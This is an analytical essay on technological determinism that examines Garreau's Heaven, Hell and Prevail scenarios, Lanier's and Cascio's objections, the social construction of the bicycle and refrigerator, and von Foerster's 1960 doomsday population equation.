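Joel Garreau, a reporter and editor at *The Washington Post*, took Kurzweil's curves seriously but doubted that they determined what would happen to people. His book *Radical Evolution* (2005) concerns genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology, which he believed were speeding one another up. He called their combined exponential growth "The Curve" and drew on interviews with researchers and forecasters to develop three scenarios of where it might lead.

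The Curve was partly conjecture. In *Odysseans of the Twenty-First Century*, the biologist James Bradley (2007) argued that objective data for such growth existed only in information technology. He also noted that Garreau had interviewed few working laboratory scientists, who know how much time and money even a modest discovery takes.

### Why Heaven and Hell are both determinist

In the Heaven Scenario, something far grander replaces present-day humanity within two generations, and disease and perhaps death disappear. Kurzweil is its main spokesman. In the Hell Scenario, humanity comes to a catastrophic end within about 25 years, for instance after a madman or a fool releases an engineered microbe. Garreau's spokesman for this scenario is Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) warned in *Why the future doesn't need us* that robotics, genetic engineering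 and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. In the Prevail Scenario, which Garreau builds around Jaron Lanier, people steer the change as it comes, with many setbacks and detours, and nobody can predict the result by extrapolating a trend.

In his prologue, *The Future of Human Nature*, Garreau gives Heaven and Hell the same plot, in which revolutionary change is coming, people can't do much about it, and everyone should hang on tight. He later called both scenarios "technodeterministic" in an essay for *Communications of the ACM*. Both assume that equipment shapes history, and the smooth curve of Moore's law drives both. Heaven is hopeful and Hell is fearful, which fits Segerstrale's observation that a determinist can be either.

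The determinist label fits Kurzweil better than it fits Joy. The theologian Curtis Thompson (2007) explains in *A Prophetic Seer Potentiating Us in the Present* that Joy's side wanted to limit the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. This proposal would be pointless if the future were already fixed, so the Hell Scenario is determinist only as a forecast of what happens if nobody takes Joy's advice. *The Future of Humankind*, a review in Scientific American, criticizes Garreau for not separating his scenarios carefully, since he grouped Joy, who feared extinction, with people who mainly feared a loss of human dignity.

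John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid had Joy in mind when they complained of tunnel vision in predictions about technology. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they agreed with him that the new technologies posed serious problems, but they thought that ignoring society made the threats look too large and the possible solutions too small.

Garreau began his book because he was puzzled that in the 1990s, when people were arguing over whether computers were the biggest thing since the printing press or since fire, he could find hardly any social upheaval to report as a newspaperman. He first thought the upheaval was delayed, since the 1950s had also been a dull decade full of new technology, and the upheaval came in the 1960s. This is Ogburn's cultural lag, in which technology still determines social change, but with a delay. Lanier's explanation is that an upheaval in proportion to the technology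 may never come, and a quiet decade is consistent with both explanations.

### Lanier's argument

Lanier doesn't dispute that computers improve exponentially. He also agrees with Kurzweil that nobody is likely to stop radical change by wishing it away, and with Joy that it could be deadly. But he denies that exponential change in technology must produce exponential change in human life. In *Prevail*, the chapter about him, he describes social progress as a "ramp", a gradual rise that doesn't accelerate or head towards any final point. A mail server that is a thousand times faster, for example, doesn't enable anybody to read a thousand times as many emails.

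He then argues that people can measure a closed system with fixed boundaries, such as a chip, but that much of life isn't a closed system. The United States Constitution has worked since the days of horse-drawn transport, so it must be very sophisticated, but there is no unit for measuring that. Forecasters who rely on graphs therefore tend to leave out whatever has no unit.

Measurements can also mislead because people adapt to machines. In *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay for the website Edge, Lanier (2000) argued that a computer might pass the Turing test because the human judge had become less intelligent. He gave the example of Americans who borrowed money they didn't need because they knew it would improve their credit ratings. The rating programs then seemed more intelligent than they were, because people had arranged their finances to suit them.

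Lanier goes too far if he means, as Garreau reports, that anything we can measure can't be all that complex. Officials can count the children who die before age five, even though that number depends on medicine, sewers, wages and much else. Lanier's argument works better as a demand that forecasters measure the effect they care about instead of the machine they expect to cause it. Nordmann made the same demand when he objected to forecasts based on the bit rate of brain implants.

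The third step is about software. Lanier thought that Kurzweil and his allies had confused the ideal computers of theory with real ones, which break down for reasons that engineers can't always find. Bugs and old code get worse as programs grow. In the Edge essay he described a "reverse Moore's law", by which software becomes slower and more bloated as processors become faster, although he admitted that speech recognition and translation had improved. He expected a Windows crash to save humanity from any robots that tried to destroy it, and told Garreau he was serious. Colonel Tim Gibson, an American military research manager, similarly worried that people expect a ten-dollar telephone to work but expect a computer to have a problem.

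Lanier also doubted that software could get around this by evolving on its own. In the essay on Edge, he observed that in every known example, things that can change quickly can't change very much. Germs adapt quickly to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

Finally, Lanier asks how to judge progress. He rejects technical advance as the measure because it reduces human beings to numbers. He is also wary of moral improvement, since people who are sure they know what is good may force it on others, and nobody has the energy to care for every living thing. He prefers to judge progress by the number, variety and depth of the ways people can connect with one another. This kind of progress starts with speech and continues through writing, drama, printing, the telephone and the internet. A new device doesn't count as progress until people do something interesting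 together with it. Giant cuttlefish display moving patterns on their skin, and Lanier hopes that people will one day communicate in a somewhat similar way, showing one another what they imagine.

This last step doesn't follow from the others. A person could agree with Lanier that society isn't on an exponential curve and still prefer to judge progress by poverty or life expectancy.

### The replies by Kurzweil and Vinge

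Lanier's colleagues told him that he was the one thinking linearly. Garreau summarises the reply Kurzweil (2001) made in *One Half of an Argument*. Kurzweil recalled that in 1985 a speech-recognition program cost $5,000, had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and needed three hours of training. By 2001 a far more accurate program cost $50, had a vocabulary of 100,000 words and needed five minutes of training.

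A hundredth of the price for a hundred times the vocabulary is a 10,000-fold gain in words per dollar, or a doubling about every 14 months. But Kurzweil estimated that the productivity of software development in general doubled only about every six years, against about one year for the price-performance of processors. Garreau writes that the "value" of software doubles every six years, which isn't quite the same, because programmers can become more productive without making anything more useful. Kurzweil based his estimate on his own firms, where three or four people could do in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier. If "a few months" means three, that is roughly a twelvefold gain, or a doubling every seven years.

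Both rates are exponential, but hardware improves much faster. After twelve years hardware would be 4,096 times better and programmers four times as productive. After thirty years hardware would be about a billion times better and programmers 32 times as productive. By Kurzweil's own figures, Lanier was right that software was not keeping pace with hardware.

Kurzweil also accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", judging a whole field by the difficulty of today's task. He recalled that in 1985, biochemists who had spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome scoffed at the goal of finishing it in fifteen years. They were wrong, which is a good answer to anyone who assumes that progress will continue at its present pace. But the genome also illustrates Lanier's first step. Bradley warned that people who pictured genes as a blueprint or a computer program expected quick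 cures because they overlooked how genes interact with proteins, cells and their surroundings. The optimists were right about the speed of sequencing, but they could infer little from it about how soon patients would benefit.

Vinge told Garreau that if people were still "plunking around with software in 2012 or 2015", it would be a very bad sign for anyone expecting a singularity soon. A good sign would be large networks that learned from experience how to reliably coordinate something like air traffic, or parallel processors that behaved like biological cells.

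The test went against an early singularity, but by Vinge's dates the kind of software he hoped for was beginning to work. In 2015 programmers still wrote almost all software by hand, and human controllers still directed aircraft. But in 2012 a neural network trained on about a million labelled photographs had easily beaten its rivals in an image recognition contest. Within about a decade, companies were using the same general approach to train programs that could hold a conversation and write code. Lanier's complaint that the basic techniques of software were not keeping up was fair in 2000, but it has held up less well than the rest of his argument, though his first two steps don't depend on it.

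### Malthus and the forecasts that failed

Garreau cites the followers of Thomas Malthus to argue that human fortunes need not follow a technical curve. They extrapolated their trends and expected industrial development to end in starvation, but Garreau writes that the problem turned out to be obesity.

The comparison is useful because population kept rising steeply, as Malthusians had expected, but the disaster they predicted did not follow. Garreau overstates the success, though, since hundreds of millions of people still go hungry. The comparison is also awkward for his case because farmers fed the larger population partly with synthetic fertiliser and better crop varieties. A determinist can therefore say that technology solved the problem and that human stubbornness had little to do with it.

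Garreau has more direct evidence in a 1950 *Popular Mechanics* article about life in 2000. It predicted eight-room synthetic houses for $5,000, furniture that a housewife could clean with a hose, candy made from old rayon underwear, and a family helicopter on the roof. It also correctly predicted that the fax machine would hurt the telegraph companies. He gives five reasons why such forecasts fail.

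| Reason for failure | Garreau's examples |
|---|---|
| The task was much more complicated than it sounded | Robot maids, electricity from nuclear fusion, an explanation of what causes cancer |
| The benefits never justified the cost | Holiday hotels in orbit |
| A newer technology overtook the expected one | CB radios as standard equipment in cars |
| Bad experience turned people against the plan | New nuclear fission plants |
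| Inventors misunderstood human behaviour | The paperless office |

Garreau considers the last reason the most important, but he doesn't count cases, so this rests on his judgement. The list also mixes two kinds of failure. Some forecasts fail because people decide what happens to a technology, as when they turn against nuclear power or keep printing their documents. Others would fail even if nobody had any choice, as when fusion proves difficult or the mobile phone makes the CB radio pointless. High costs involve both, because they depend on physics and on what people will pay for.

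### The crowds in Manila

Garreau's main example of new group behaviour is "swarming", in which people with mobile phones gather quickly without a leader. At the University of St Andrews, admirers of Prince William texted each other when they saw him, and once more than a hundred women arrived at the bar where he was drinking. In the Philippines in 2000 and 2001, crowds that gathered through phone messages helped to drive President Joseph Estrada, who was accused of massive corruption, from power. Alex Magno, a political scientist there, compared it to ordering a pizza, with a rally delivered in 30 minutes. When a message told them that a protest was starting, office workers could take the lift down to the street, shout for a while and go back to work.

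This is fairly good evidence of bottom-up agency. Phone companies sold phones for making calls, and ordinary Filipinos found a political use for them. People in many other countries owned the same phones without removing a president. Garreau's older examples also suggest that equipment doesn't determine the outcome. Protesters used fax machines at Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the Chinese government crushed them. Cassette recordings helped the Iranian revolution and photocopiers helped Solidarity in Poland, but the two countries ended up with very different governments. A soft determinist can accept all of this and still argue that the Manila rallies could not have formed so quickly without phones.

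It is harder to say whether such crowds are progress by Lanier's standard. Some of the young people Garreau met in Washington admitted that constant contact encouraged them to flit from one place to another, and one said that it was true love when somebody turned off their phone for you. In his essay for Communications of the ACM, Garreau suggested that eBay, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter might be early signs of the Prevail Scenario. But Lanier, in *Jaron Lanier on Staying Human*, an extract from his book *You Are Not a Gadget*, complained that Facebook and Twitter made people seem more abstract. The two men who did most to define the scenario therefore disagreed about whether these websites showed it happening. Lanier cares about the depth of people's connections, and although a company can count connections, he has no unit for measuring their depth, just as he has none for the Constitution.

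### Cascio's case against inevitability

The futurist Jamais Cascio took a similar position in *Open the Future* (2004), before Garreau's book came out. He argued that people who long for a singularity and people who dread it both make the mistake of treating the public as spectators. He wrote that technological development isn't a law of the universe, and that people can and should choose the future they want.

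Cascio opposed bans on dangerous research. In 2000 he had debated Joy, who wanted international control of AI and nanotechnology, modelled on the control of nuclear weapons. Cascio answered that bans push such work into secret laboratories run by governments, companies or sects. He proposed openness instead, so that millions of people could look for flaws and prepare defences, as volunteers do with open-source software. He also cited Folding@home, a project in which tens of thousands of people lent their home computers to protein research.

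The comparison with software is the doubtful part of the argument. A programmer who finds a flaw can distribute a fix worldwide within hours, whereas a biologist who recognises a new pathogen still has to develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. Meanwhile, anyone who read the published recipe may already be making the pathogen.

Cascio still considered the singularity inevitable, but because of international politics rather than technology. He thought that no country would risk falling behind its rivals, whatever treaties it had signed, and wrote that "Technology doesn't make the singularity inevitable; the need for power does". If he is right about rivalry, citizens may influence what kind of singularity they get but have little say over whether it comes. Vinge, whom Garreau places on the other side of the debate, held much the same view.

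In a 2007 talk published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Cascio also argued that people shape even the machines they don't understand. When a program evolves by trial and error and nobody understands the result, a person has still chosen the goal and the rule for selecting the winners. The first machines able to redesign themselves will therefore start with interests and abilities that reflect their makers' choices, including choices the makers didn't notice. Cascio told his audience of singularity enthusiasts that a few hundred people in one room should not make those choices for everybody. He argued persuasively that people make the choices, but those people may be a small group, as Green's history of the computer also showed. Cascio admitted that he might not yet know how to include everyone else.

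### Faith without a path

Garreau calls his scenario a faith in "human cussedness" and admits that it describes no path to its outcome. He writes that unkind readers may think it requires a very large miracle, and sympathetic ones many millions of small miracles. In its defence, he points out that all scenarios rest on assumptions that nobody can prove. But Kurzweil's assumptions at least produce dated predictions that can be shown to be wrong, whereas Garreau expects surprises, so his scenario is compatible with almost any future in which people still make decisions.

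The historical support for the Prevail scenario is also weaker than it looks. Garreau relies on humanity's record of muddling through, such as Britain's defiance of Nazi Germany. But the people who tell such stories belong to societies that survived, so the record is biased towards success. Thompson thought Garreau underestimated how self-centred human decisions tend to be, and suggested he should have balanced his chapters "Prevail" and "Transcend" with two more called "Flounder" and "Limit". Many people acting without central direction can create problems, such as traffic jams, as easily as they solve them.

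*Objectifying Humans* (Neumann, 2013) reads Garreau through the work of Jacques Ellul. Neumann writes that Ellul might grant that technology doesn't have to determine history, but would add that people chose long ago to let it. He describes how each technique creates a need for the next. Each step is a reasonable response to the one before, though nobody chose the whole series. The web became too large to navigate, so engineers built search engines. People who skim through search results have trouble concentrating, so they take drugs to concentrate, and one day they may connect their brains directly to the internet.

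Neumann offers no evidence that search engines caused attention disorders, but the pattern he describes is real. Lanier's borrowers, who take out loans to meet a program's criteria, are an example. Lanier thinks they can notice what they are doing and refuse, whereas Neumann reads Ellul as implying that only something like a nuclear electromagnetic pulse or a solar storm could stop the system. That seems too strong, since Germany closed its last three nuclear power stations in 2023 although they still worked. An Ellulian could answer that Germans turned to other techniques for making electricity, but if every refusal is counted as further evidence for the theory, no refusal could disprove it.

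### The early warning signs

Garreau made his own scenario easier to test by listing nine signs that it was coming true:

- Resistance to the curves of change has an actual effect worldwide.
- People around the world come to regard certain technologies of human development and enhancement as worth slowing or stopping, much as they prevented the use of nuclear weapons in the second half of the twentieth century.
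- Technologies that seemed inevitable take much longer than expected, and popular forecasts from the early 2000s come to look as foolish as older ones about self-cleaning houses, paperless offices and hotels on Mars.
- Scientists choose to abandon research that they consider too dangerous.
- Researchers decline funding for topics that they consider too perilous for humanity, putting ethics ahead of promotion, tenure, graduate students and curiosity.
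- Researchers decline funding from organisations that they consider too problematic, such as corporations and the military.
- Moore's law stops being a reliable guide because it has hit fundamental physical limits.
- People no longer see computing power as growing exponentially, because software can't keep up.
- Exponential changes in technology show little correlation with the development of society.

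Some of these would be poor evidence of human choice. If Moore's law slows down because transistors can't shrink any further, the cause is a physical limit. Delays are ambiguous for the same reason. Resistance and restraint are better evidence, although by Garreau's demanding standard, protest that merely moves the work from North America to Asia doesn't count. AI companies have recently paused some of their work, but there is a clearer case in biology of researchers giving up a project because of its dangers.

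The project was to build a mirror bacterium. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known organisms build their proteins and DNA from the same set of forms. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set throughout. In the *Science* paper *Confronting risks of mirror life* (December 2024), Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists called on researchers not to create one. They feared that it might spread without limit, because human, animal and plant immune systems would fail to recognise it and the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check would be unable to attack it. They would reconsider only if strong evidence of safety emerged. They did not ask chemists to stop making individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs.

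Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up, which is what Garreau's sign describes. No law required her to stop, and the call to stop came from people with the skill and the professional incentive to go ahead. This counts against the claim that scientists will build whatever they can, and against Cascio's expectation that restraint must be imposed from above and will drive the work underground.

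But restraint has required little sacrifice so far. The signatories thought that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, and no company was waiting to sell one. In October 2026 their call was less than two years old, so no one had yet had to resist completing a nearly finished organism. It may be harder to decide whether to build a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the cell's protein-making machinery. Drug developers could use it to make mirror-image proteins cheaply, but it would also bring a complete mirror cell much closer.

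## How the bicycle got its shape

Most of Garreau's warning signs concern choices that people have yet to make. Histories of older technologies are easier to check because historians can compare the successful design with its rivals. The bicycle is the best-known example. In the 1870s, a fashionable bicycle had a front wheel up to five feet high, with the rider perched on top. By the late 1890s, almost every new bicycle had two low wheels of similar size, a chain and air-filled tyres, much like a bicycle today.

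Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, used this change to set out the *social construction of technology*, a research programme that explains a technology's final form by the groups that used, bought, built or opposed it. They borrowed the approach from sociologists of science, some of whom held that true and false beliefs need the same kind of explanation. On this view, a sociologist shouldn't explain belief in X-rays by their existence but belief in N-rays, a supposed radiation that turned out not to exist, by human error. Similarly, a historian can't explain the modern bicycle's success just by calling it the better design, even if it was, because people first had to agree on what a bicycle should be good at.

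### Why the front wheel grew

On early bicycles, the pedals turned the front wheel directly. As the engineer S. S. Wilson explained in Scientific American (1973), one turn of the pedals therefore moved the bicycle forward by the circumference of the wheel, perhaps 10 feet. To go further with each turn while keeping this simple drive, makers had to enlarge the wheel. A 60-inch wheel covered almost 16 feet (60 inches times π), about as far as a modern bicycle goes per turn. The length of the rider's legs limited the size of the wheel, since his feet had to reach the pedals.

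A chain removes this limit, because it can make the wheel turn more than once for each turn of the pedals:

distance per turn = π × wheel diameter × (teeth on the pedal sprocket ÷ teeth on the wheel sprocket)

A 27-inch wheel also covers almost 16 feet per turn of the pedals if the pedal sprocket has 2.25 times as many teeth as the wheel sprocket. Riders who wanted speed therefore needed a big wheel only until they had a good chain. This engineering constraint doesn't explain why they put speed first on a machine that could throw them over the handlebars if the front wheel hit a stone.

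### One bicycle, several machines

Pinch and Bijker looked for the answer among the riders. They defined a *relevant social group* as a set of people, organised or not, who all attach the same meaning to an object. The high-wheeler's riders were mostly "young men of means and nerve", who rode for sport more than for transport. According to David Herlihy's *Bicycle* (2004), the machine cost too much to become the "people's nag", a cheap substitute for a horse. The danger was part of the appeal for these young men, but an older man who only wanted to get somewhere might think the same machine too dangerous to ride. *Interpretive flexibility* means that groups can understand one object so differently that they disagree about what it is for and what is wrong with it.

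Women faced disapproval as well as danger. In 1885 a magazine told a young lady that riding a bicycle was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way of getting to church on Sunday. People accepted women on tricycles. *The Mechanical Horse* (Guroff, 2016) reports that a woman who performed on a high-wheeler in the early 1880s seemed to another woman "a sort of semi-monster". About ten years later, a cyclist named Allen caused a scandal by showing her legs in public, but by then people no longer thought it odd for a woman to ride a bicycle.

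Pinch and Bijker also included "anti-cyclists", people who did not want to ride but to whom the bicycle still meant something. The Reverend L. Meadows White, who wrote a book about his cycling tour, complained that people threw stones at him, pushed sticks into his wheels and hurled caps into the machinery, especially in villages where school had just finished.

In this method, a feature is a problem only if some group has trouble with it, and the solution can be social as well as mechanical. If a woman couldn't ride a high-wheeler in a skirt, a manufacturer could sell her a tricycle, or her neighbours could get used to seeing women in trousers.

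The evidence about women is weaker than it first appears. Pinch and Bijker say that makers expected women to become important customers, and they quote a reviewer who noticed many low-wheeled bicycles for ladies at a trade exhibition in 1890. But low-wheeled bicycles had already been on sale for several years. The review is good evidence that manufacturers adapted them for women, but not that manufacturers first lowered the wheels because women wanted it.

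### How the arguments ended

Makers tried many ways to reconcile speed with safety. Some modified the high-wheeler to make a fall less likely, as with the Xtraordinary (1878) and the Facile (1879). Harry Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 had a lower front wheel and a chain drive to the back wheel. The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry, *Lawson 'Bicyclette', 1879*, calls it the "first step in the evolution of the modern safety cycle".

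Pinch and Bijker objected to this way of telling the story. The Bicyclette failed commercially, while some of the modified high-wheelers went into commercial production, so a buyer in 1880 could hardly have known which design later bicycles would follow. Pinch and Bijker dated the invention of the safety bicycle to the period from 1879 to 1898. By 1898, people no longer needed to mention the rear chain, the diamond-shaped frame or the air tyres, because they took them for granted.

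*Closure* happens when the groups stop treating a design as an open question. *The Social Construction*, lecture notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, describes two ways of reaching it. In rhetorical closure, a manufacturer persuades people that the problem has gone away, for instance by advertising a bicycle as safe. In the other kind, people come to see the disputed feature as the solution to a different problem.

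The air tyre is the standard example of this second kind. John Boyd Dunlop developed it in Belfast in the late 1880s to reduce vibration, which was worse on small wheels. An 1889 cycling book, discussed in The Public Domain Review, praised it as "one of the grandest ideas in the way of anti-vibration" but raised the concern that it would cut and collapse. Many people also thought it ugly, and racing cyclists didn't much care about vibration. But after Willie Hume won races in Belfast on Dunlop's tyres in May 1889, racers soon wanted them for speed, so people who had disagreed about whether vibration was a problem could now agree on the tyre.

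Comfort and speed are more closely linked than this account suggests. A solid tyre that hits a stone jolts the bicycle and rider upwards, which wastes some of the rider's effort. An air tyre gives way around the stone, which makes it both more comfortable and faster. Racers who had lost to riders on air tyres didn't need anyone to reinterpret the tyre for them. But race results only persuade people who care about winning races. If the customers who mattered had been farmers riding to market, punctures might have counted against the tyre for much longer.

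### Clayton's challenge to the history

In 2002 the cycling historian Nick Clayton attacked the whole account in the journal *Technology and Culture*, arguing that Pinch and Bijker had relied on secondary histories full of errors. They replied in the same journal, defending their method and the general argument they had used the bicycle to illustrate.

The old histories were unreliable. Many credit the Scottish blacksmith Kirkpatrick Macmillan with building a treadle-driven bicycle in 1839. Wilson repeated this as fact, as did Bijker in a 1995 book, but the historians Hadland and Lessing (2014) call it a debunked myth. The mistake does little harm to Pinch and Bijker's argument, because even in the traditional story Macmillan's machine was never popular. Their argument would suffer much more if racers had never resisted the air tyre, or if older riders had never wanted a safer machine.

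Pinch and Bijker were right that a method can be sound even if an example used to illustrate it is faulty. But most people who cite the bicycle against determinism use it as evidence of what happened, so the facts have to be correct.

### Who had the power to choose

Other critics accepted the history but thought the method left out power. In a 1986 passage that STS Infrastructures quotes, the sociologist Stewart Russell wrote that an explanation must cover both what groups think of an object and "what they are able to do about it". Hans Klein and Daniel Lee Kleinman developed the point in *The Social Construction of Technology*, arguing that the method hides differences in power between groups and needs ideas from political economy and the sociology of organisations.

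Ruth Schwartz Cowan, a historian of technology, had already described a similar case in *How the Refrigerator Got Its Hum* (1985). From the 1920s, American households could buy two kinds of mechanical refrigerator. The Wilson Quarterly's *Dynamic Duo Confronts Refrigerator Menace* explains that in the usual kind, a motor compresses a gas until it gives off heat and turns liquid. The liquid then expands, cools and absorbs heat from the food compartment. In an absorption refrigerator, a gas flame drives the cooling cycle instead. It needs no compressor, so it doesn't hum and has fewer places to leak. Having fewer places to leak was a serious advantage when refrigerants were poisonous. Albert Einstein took up refrigerator design after reading about a family killed by leaking fumes.

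Cowan argued that the compressor succeeded because much richer companies backed it. General Electric, General Motors and Westinghouse could pay for years of development and advertising. General Electric also sold equipment to power companies, which stood to gain from an appliance that used electricity day and night. Servel, the main American manufacturer of gas refrigerators, had far fewer resources. In Improbable Research's *To fail by looking at all 'failed' technology as failure* (2012), the journalist Maggie Koerth-Baker takes Cowan's key point to be that the world is full of "failed machines" that worked perfectly well.

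The National Park Service gives customers a larger role in its account of Servel. The company employed as many as 7,000 people and made gas refrigerators until 1957, when it went out of business because Americans preferred all-electric kitchens. Customers could choose between gas and electric refrigerators for about thirty years, so it is hard to say that the electrical companies simply imposed their product.

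But those companies had spent the same thirty years advertising electric kitchens and improving the compressor. Chemists working for General Motors, for instance, found a non-poisonous refrigerant, which removed one of the compressor's worst faults. By 1957 customers may well have been right to prefer the compressor refrigerator, partly because so much money had gone into it. Cowan's explanation seems stronger for the early years, when the gas refrigerator had the better case on safety and noise.

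The refrigerator is still evidence against determinism, since a company's advertising budget, like a cyclist's taste for danger, is not a law of technology. But like Green's history of the computer, it is poor evidence for bottom-up agency.

Langdon Winner, who had compared modern societies to sleepwalkers, made a broader complaint in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993). He asked who decides which groups are relevant, and what becomes of people who are affected by a technology but never had a say in it. He also objected that these scholars explained how technologies arise but took little interest in what happened to people afterwards.

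The air tyre illustrates his point well, although it isn't his example. Demand for rubber, first for bicycles and later for cars, enriched the regime of King Leopold II of Belgium in the Congo. Leopold's agents forced villagers to gather wild rubber by taking hostages and killing or mutilating people. The success of the air tyre affected these villagers more than it affected any cyclist, but they attached no shared meaning to the bicycle, so a historian following Pinch and Bijker's definition would have no reason to mention them.

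Defenders of the method can fairly reply that it was only meant to explain why objects have the form they do. But people argue about determinism partly because they want to know whether society can control what technology does to it, and they can't learn that from a history that stops in 1898.

### Whether every path led to the same design

A determinist can accept nearly all of this and answer that the groups quarrelled for twenty years and still ended up with the most efficient design. The high-wheeler let riders go fast without a good chain. In 1880 the engineer Hans Renold patented a much better chain, which fits Heilbroner's observation that inventors have to wait for other industries to supply the parts. Once makers could buy good chains, a low bicycle could be as fast as a high one and much safer, so the young men's love of danger could only delay it. Wilson regarded the Rover, a low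 bicycle with a rear chain introduced in 1885, as essentially the final form.

That is a strong argument, and Pinch and Bijker didn't really refute it. They wrote that the successful stages were not the only possible ones, but they also called this many-directional view "essential to any social constructivist account". That makes it an assumption of their method, so the bicycle's history can't count as proof of it. Their list of rejected designs shows that people tried other designs, but not that any would have served riders as well.

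The recumbent is a better counterexample. Its rider leans back with the pedals in front, which reduces wind resistance. In 1933 the French cyclist Francis Faure rode one just over 45 kilometres in an hour, further than anyone had ridden in that time on an ordinary bicycle. The following year the Union Cycliste Internationale (UCI), which governs the sport, excluded recumbents from its races. By then the sport had a settled idea of what a bicycle was, and the UCI could enforce it. Ahmed (2014) finds Pinch and Bijker's theory useful for the safety bicycle, but argues that the recumbent's fate can't be understood without considering the UCI's power.

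If efficiency alone had decided the bicycle's shape, racers would probably have switched to recumbents as quickly as they had switched to air tyres. But the ban covered only racing, so commuters could still have bought recumbents. Most didn't, perhaps because recumbents are awkward on steep hills and harder to see in traffic.

The Rover's design was not quite final. Rosen's *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* links the later appearance of the mountain bike with the industry's change from mass production of standard models to more flexible manufacturing. A determinist can fairly point out that a mountain bike still has two similar wheels, a chain and air tyres.

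The evidence about timing is clearer. Robert William Thomson patented an air tyre for carriages in 1845, more than forty years before Dunlop, who apparently didn't know about it. Thomson's tyres worked, but they were expensive and few people wanted them. By Dunlop's time, many cyclists were riding on small, hard wheels and had a reason to buy air tyres. A forecaster in 1850 who knew that air tyres were possible would still have had to foresee the cycling craze to predict when they would catch on.

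The bicycle's history is therefore evidence that people had some choice over its design and rather more over when it arrived. It is much weaker evidence that they could have chosen to have no bicycles at all, because almost every group in the story wanted a bicycle of some kind. The anti-cyclists did not, but they had only sticks and stones to stop it with.

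## The 1960 equation that sent world population to infinity in 2026

In 1960, three researchers in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois tried to work out where the world's population was heading. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to about two thousand years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. In early October 2026, five weeks before that date, the world has about 8.3 billion people.

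### Why growth might speed up

Biologists had long described populations with S-curves, because animals such as fruit flies in a milk bottle end up competing for food. Von Foerster and colleagues accepted this for creatures that can't communicate well, but argued that people can form coalitions. If enough people cooperate, humanity becomes in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger population would then be better at keeping its members alive, and would grow at a higher percentage rate than a smaller one.

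Let *N* be the population, *t* the year and *a* the yearly growth rate, which is births minus deaths per person:

dN/dt = aN

If *a* is constant, growth is exponential. In an S-curve, *a* falls as *N* rises. The three authors made it rise instead:

a = a₀N^(1/k)

They took the constants a₀ and *k* from the data. When *k* is 1, twice as many people means twice the growth rate, and the first equation becomes:

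dN/dt = a₀N²

1/N therefore falls by the same amount, a₀, every year. At that steady rate it reaches zero on a definite date, t₀, when *N* becomes infinite. The solution is N = 1/(a₀(t₀ − t)), a hyperbola. For other values of *k*, it is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where *K* is another constant.

With 24 published estimates of world population, the best fit was:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that setting it to exactly 1 barely changes the curve, and the population estimates typically lie about 7 per cent from it. The margin of error on the date was five and a half years either way, so naming a specific day, 13 November, was a joke. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out that it was von Foerster's birthday.

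Von Foerster and colleagues were confident about the year partly because they had to extrapolate only 4 per cent of the time since Christ beyond their last observation, but in that interval the population had to go from three billion to infinity. Their margin of error is also valid only if the curve has the right shape. Yakovenko reports that Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as the final year and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. Someone with data up to 2000 would have had trouble choosing between the three years.

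### A forecast meant to defeat itself

In 1960, Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* explained that von Foerster wanted to draw attention to a dispute over birth control and didn't really believe the population would become infinite. Pessimists expected population to outgrow the food supply, while optimists trusted technology to keep food production up with it. Von Foerster and colleagues thought the optimists were right about food, because population had stayed close to the curve through several technological revolutions. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

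They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. In 1960 this meant halving the birth rate, to an average of just over two children per family. The measures they mentioned included legislation and heavy taxes on larger families. They also mentioned emigration into space, though they regretted that the travellers could not be allowed to return.

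So the people who produced the most alarming curve in this history thought humanity could avoid following it. Like Joy, they believed the outcome was determined only if nobody acted. But every measure they listed, apart from space travel, was for governments to carry out, and they didn't consider that parents might have fewer children without new controls.

They were right about food, at least in the sense that production kept up. *Population decline*, a review of research on falling fertility, notes that the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrongly predicted in 1971 that by 2000 the United Kingdom would be a group of impoverished islands with 70 million hungry people.

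### What demographers objected to

*Science* printed two batches of letters about the article in 1961, the second including a contribution from the demographer Ansley Coale. The dispute was about what a forecaster has to know. Demographers work from births and deaths at each age and ask what might change them. The doomsday equation uses only the total population, on the theory that communication between people drives everything else.

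Because the fitted formula leaves out births, it can predict growth faster than people can reproduce. Its yearly growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left before doomsday, which comes to 25 per cent by the end of 2022. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population, so every one of them would have needed to have a baby that year, with nobody dying. The curve therefore had to fail some years before doomsday, but the equation gives no way to work out how many.

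Coale disliked arguments from population size in general. *Attending to history in climate change–demography research* quotes his 1968 remark that even half as many Americans could ruin their drinking water if they discharged waste without restriction. Demographers also had reason to distrust fitted curves that predicted a limit to growth. *World Population Growth* (Dorn, 1964; first published in 1962) cites the doomsday paper along with a 1920 study by Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed, whose S-curve capped the population of the United States at about 197 million. The country passed that figure in the 1960s.

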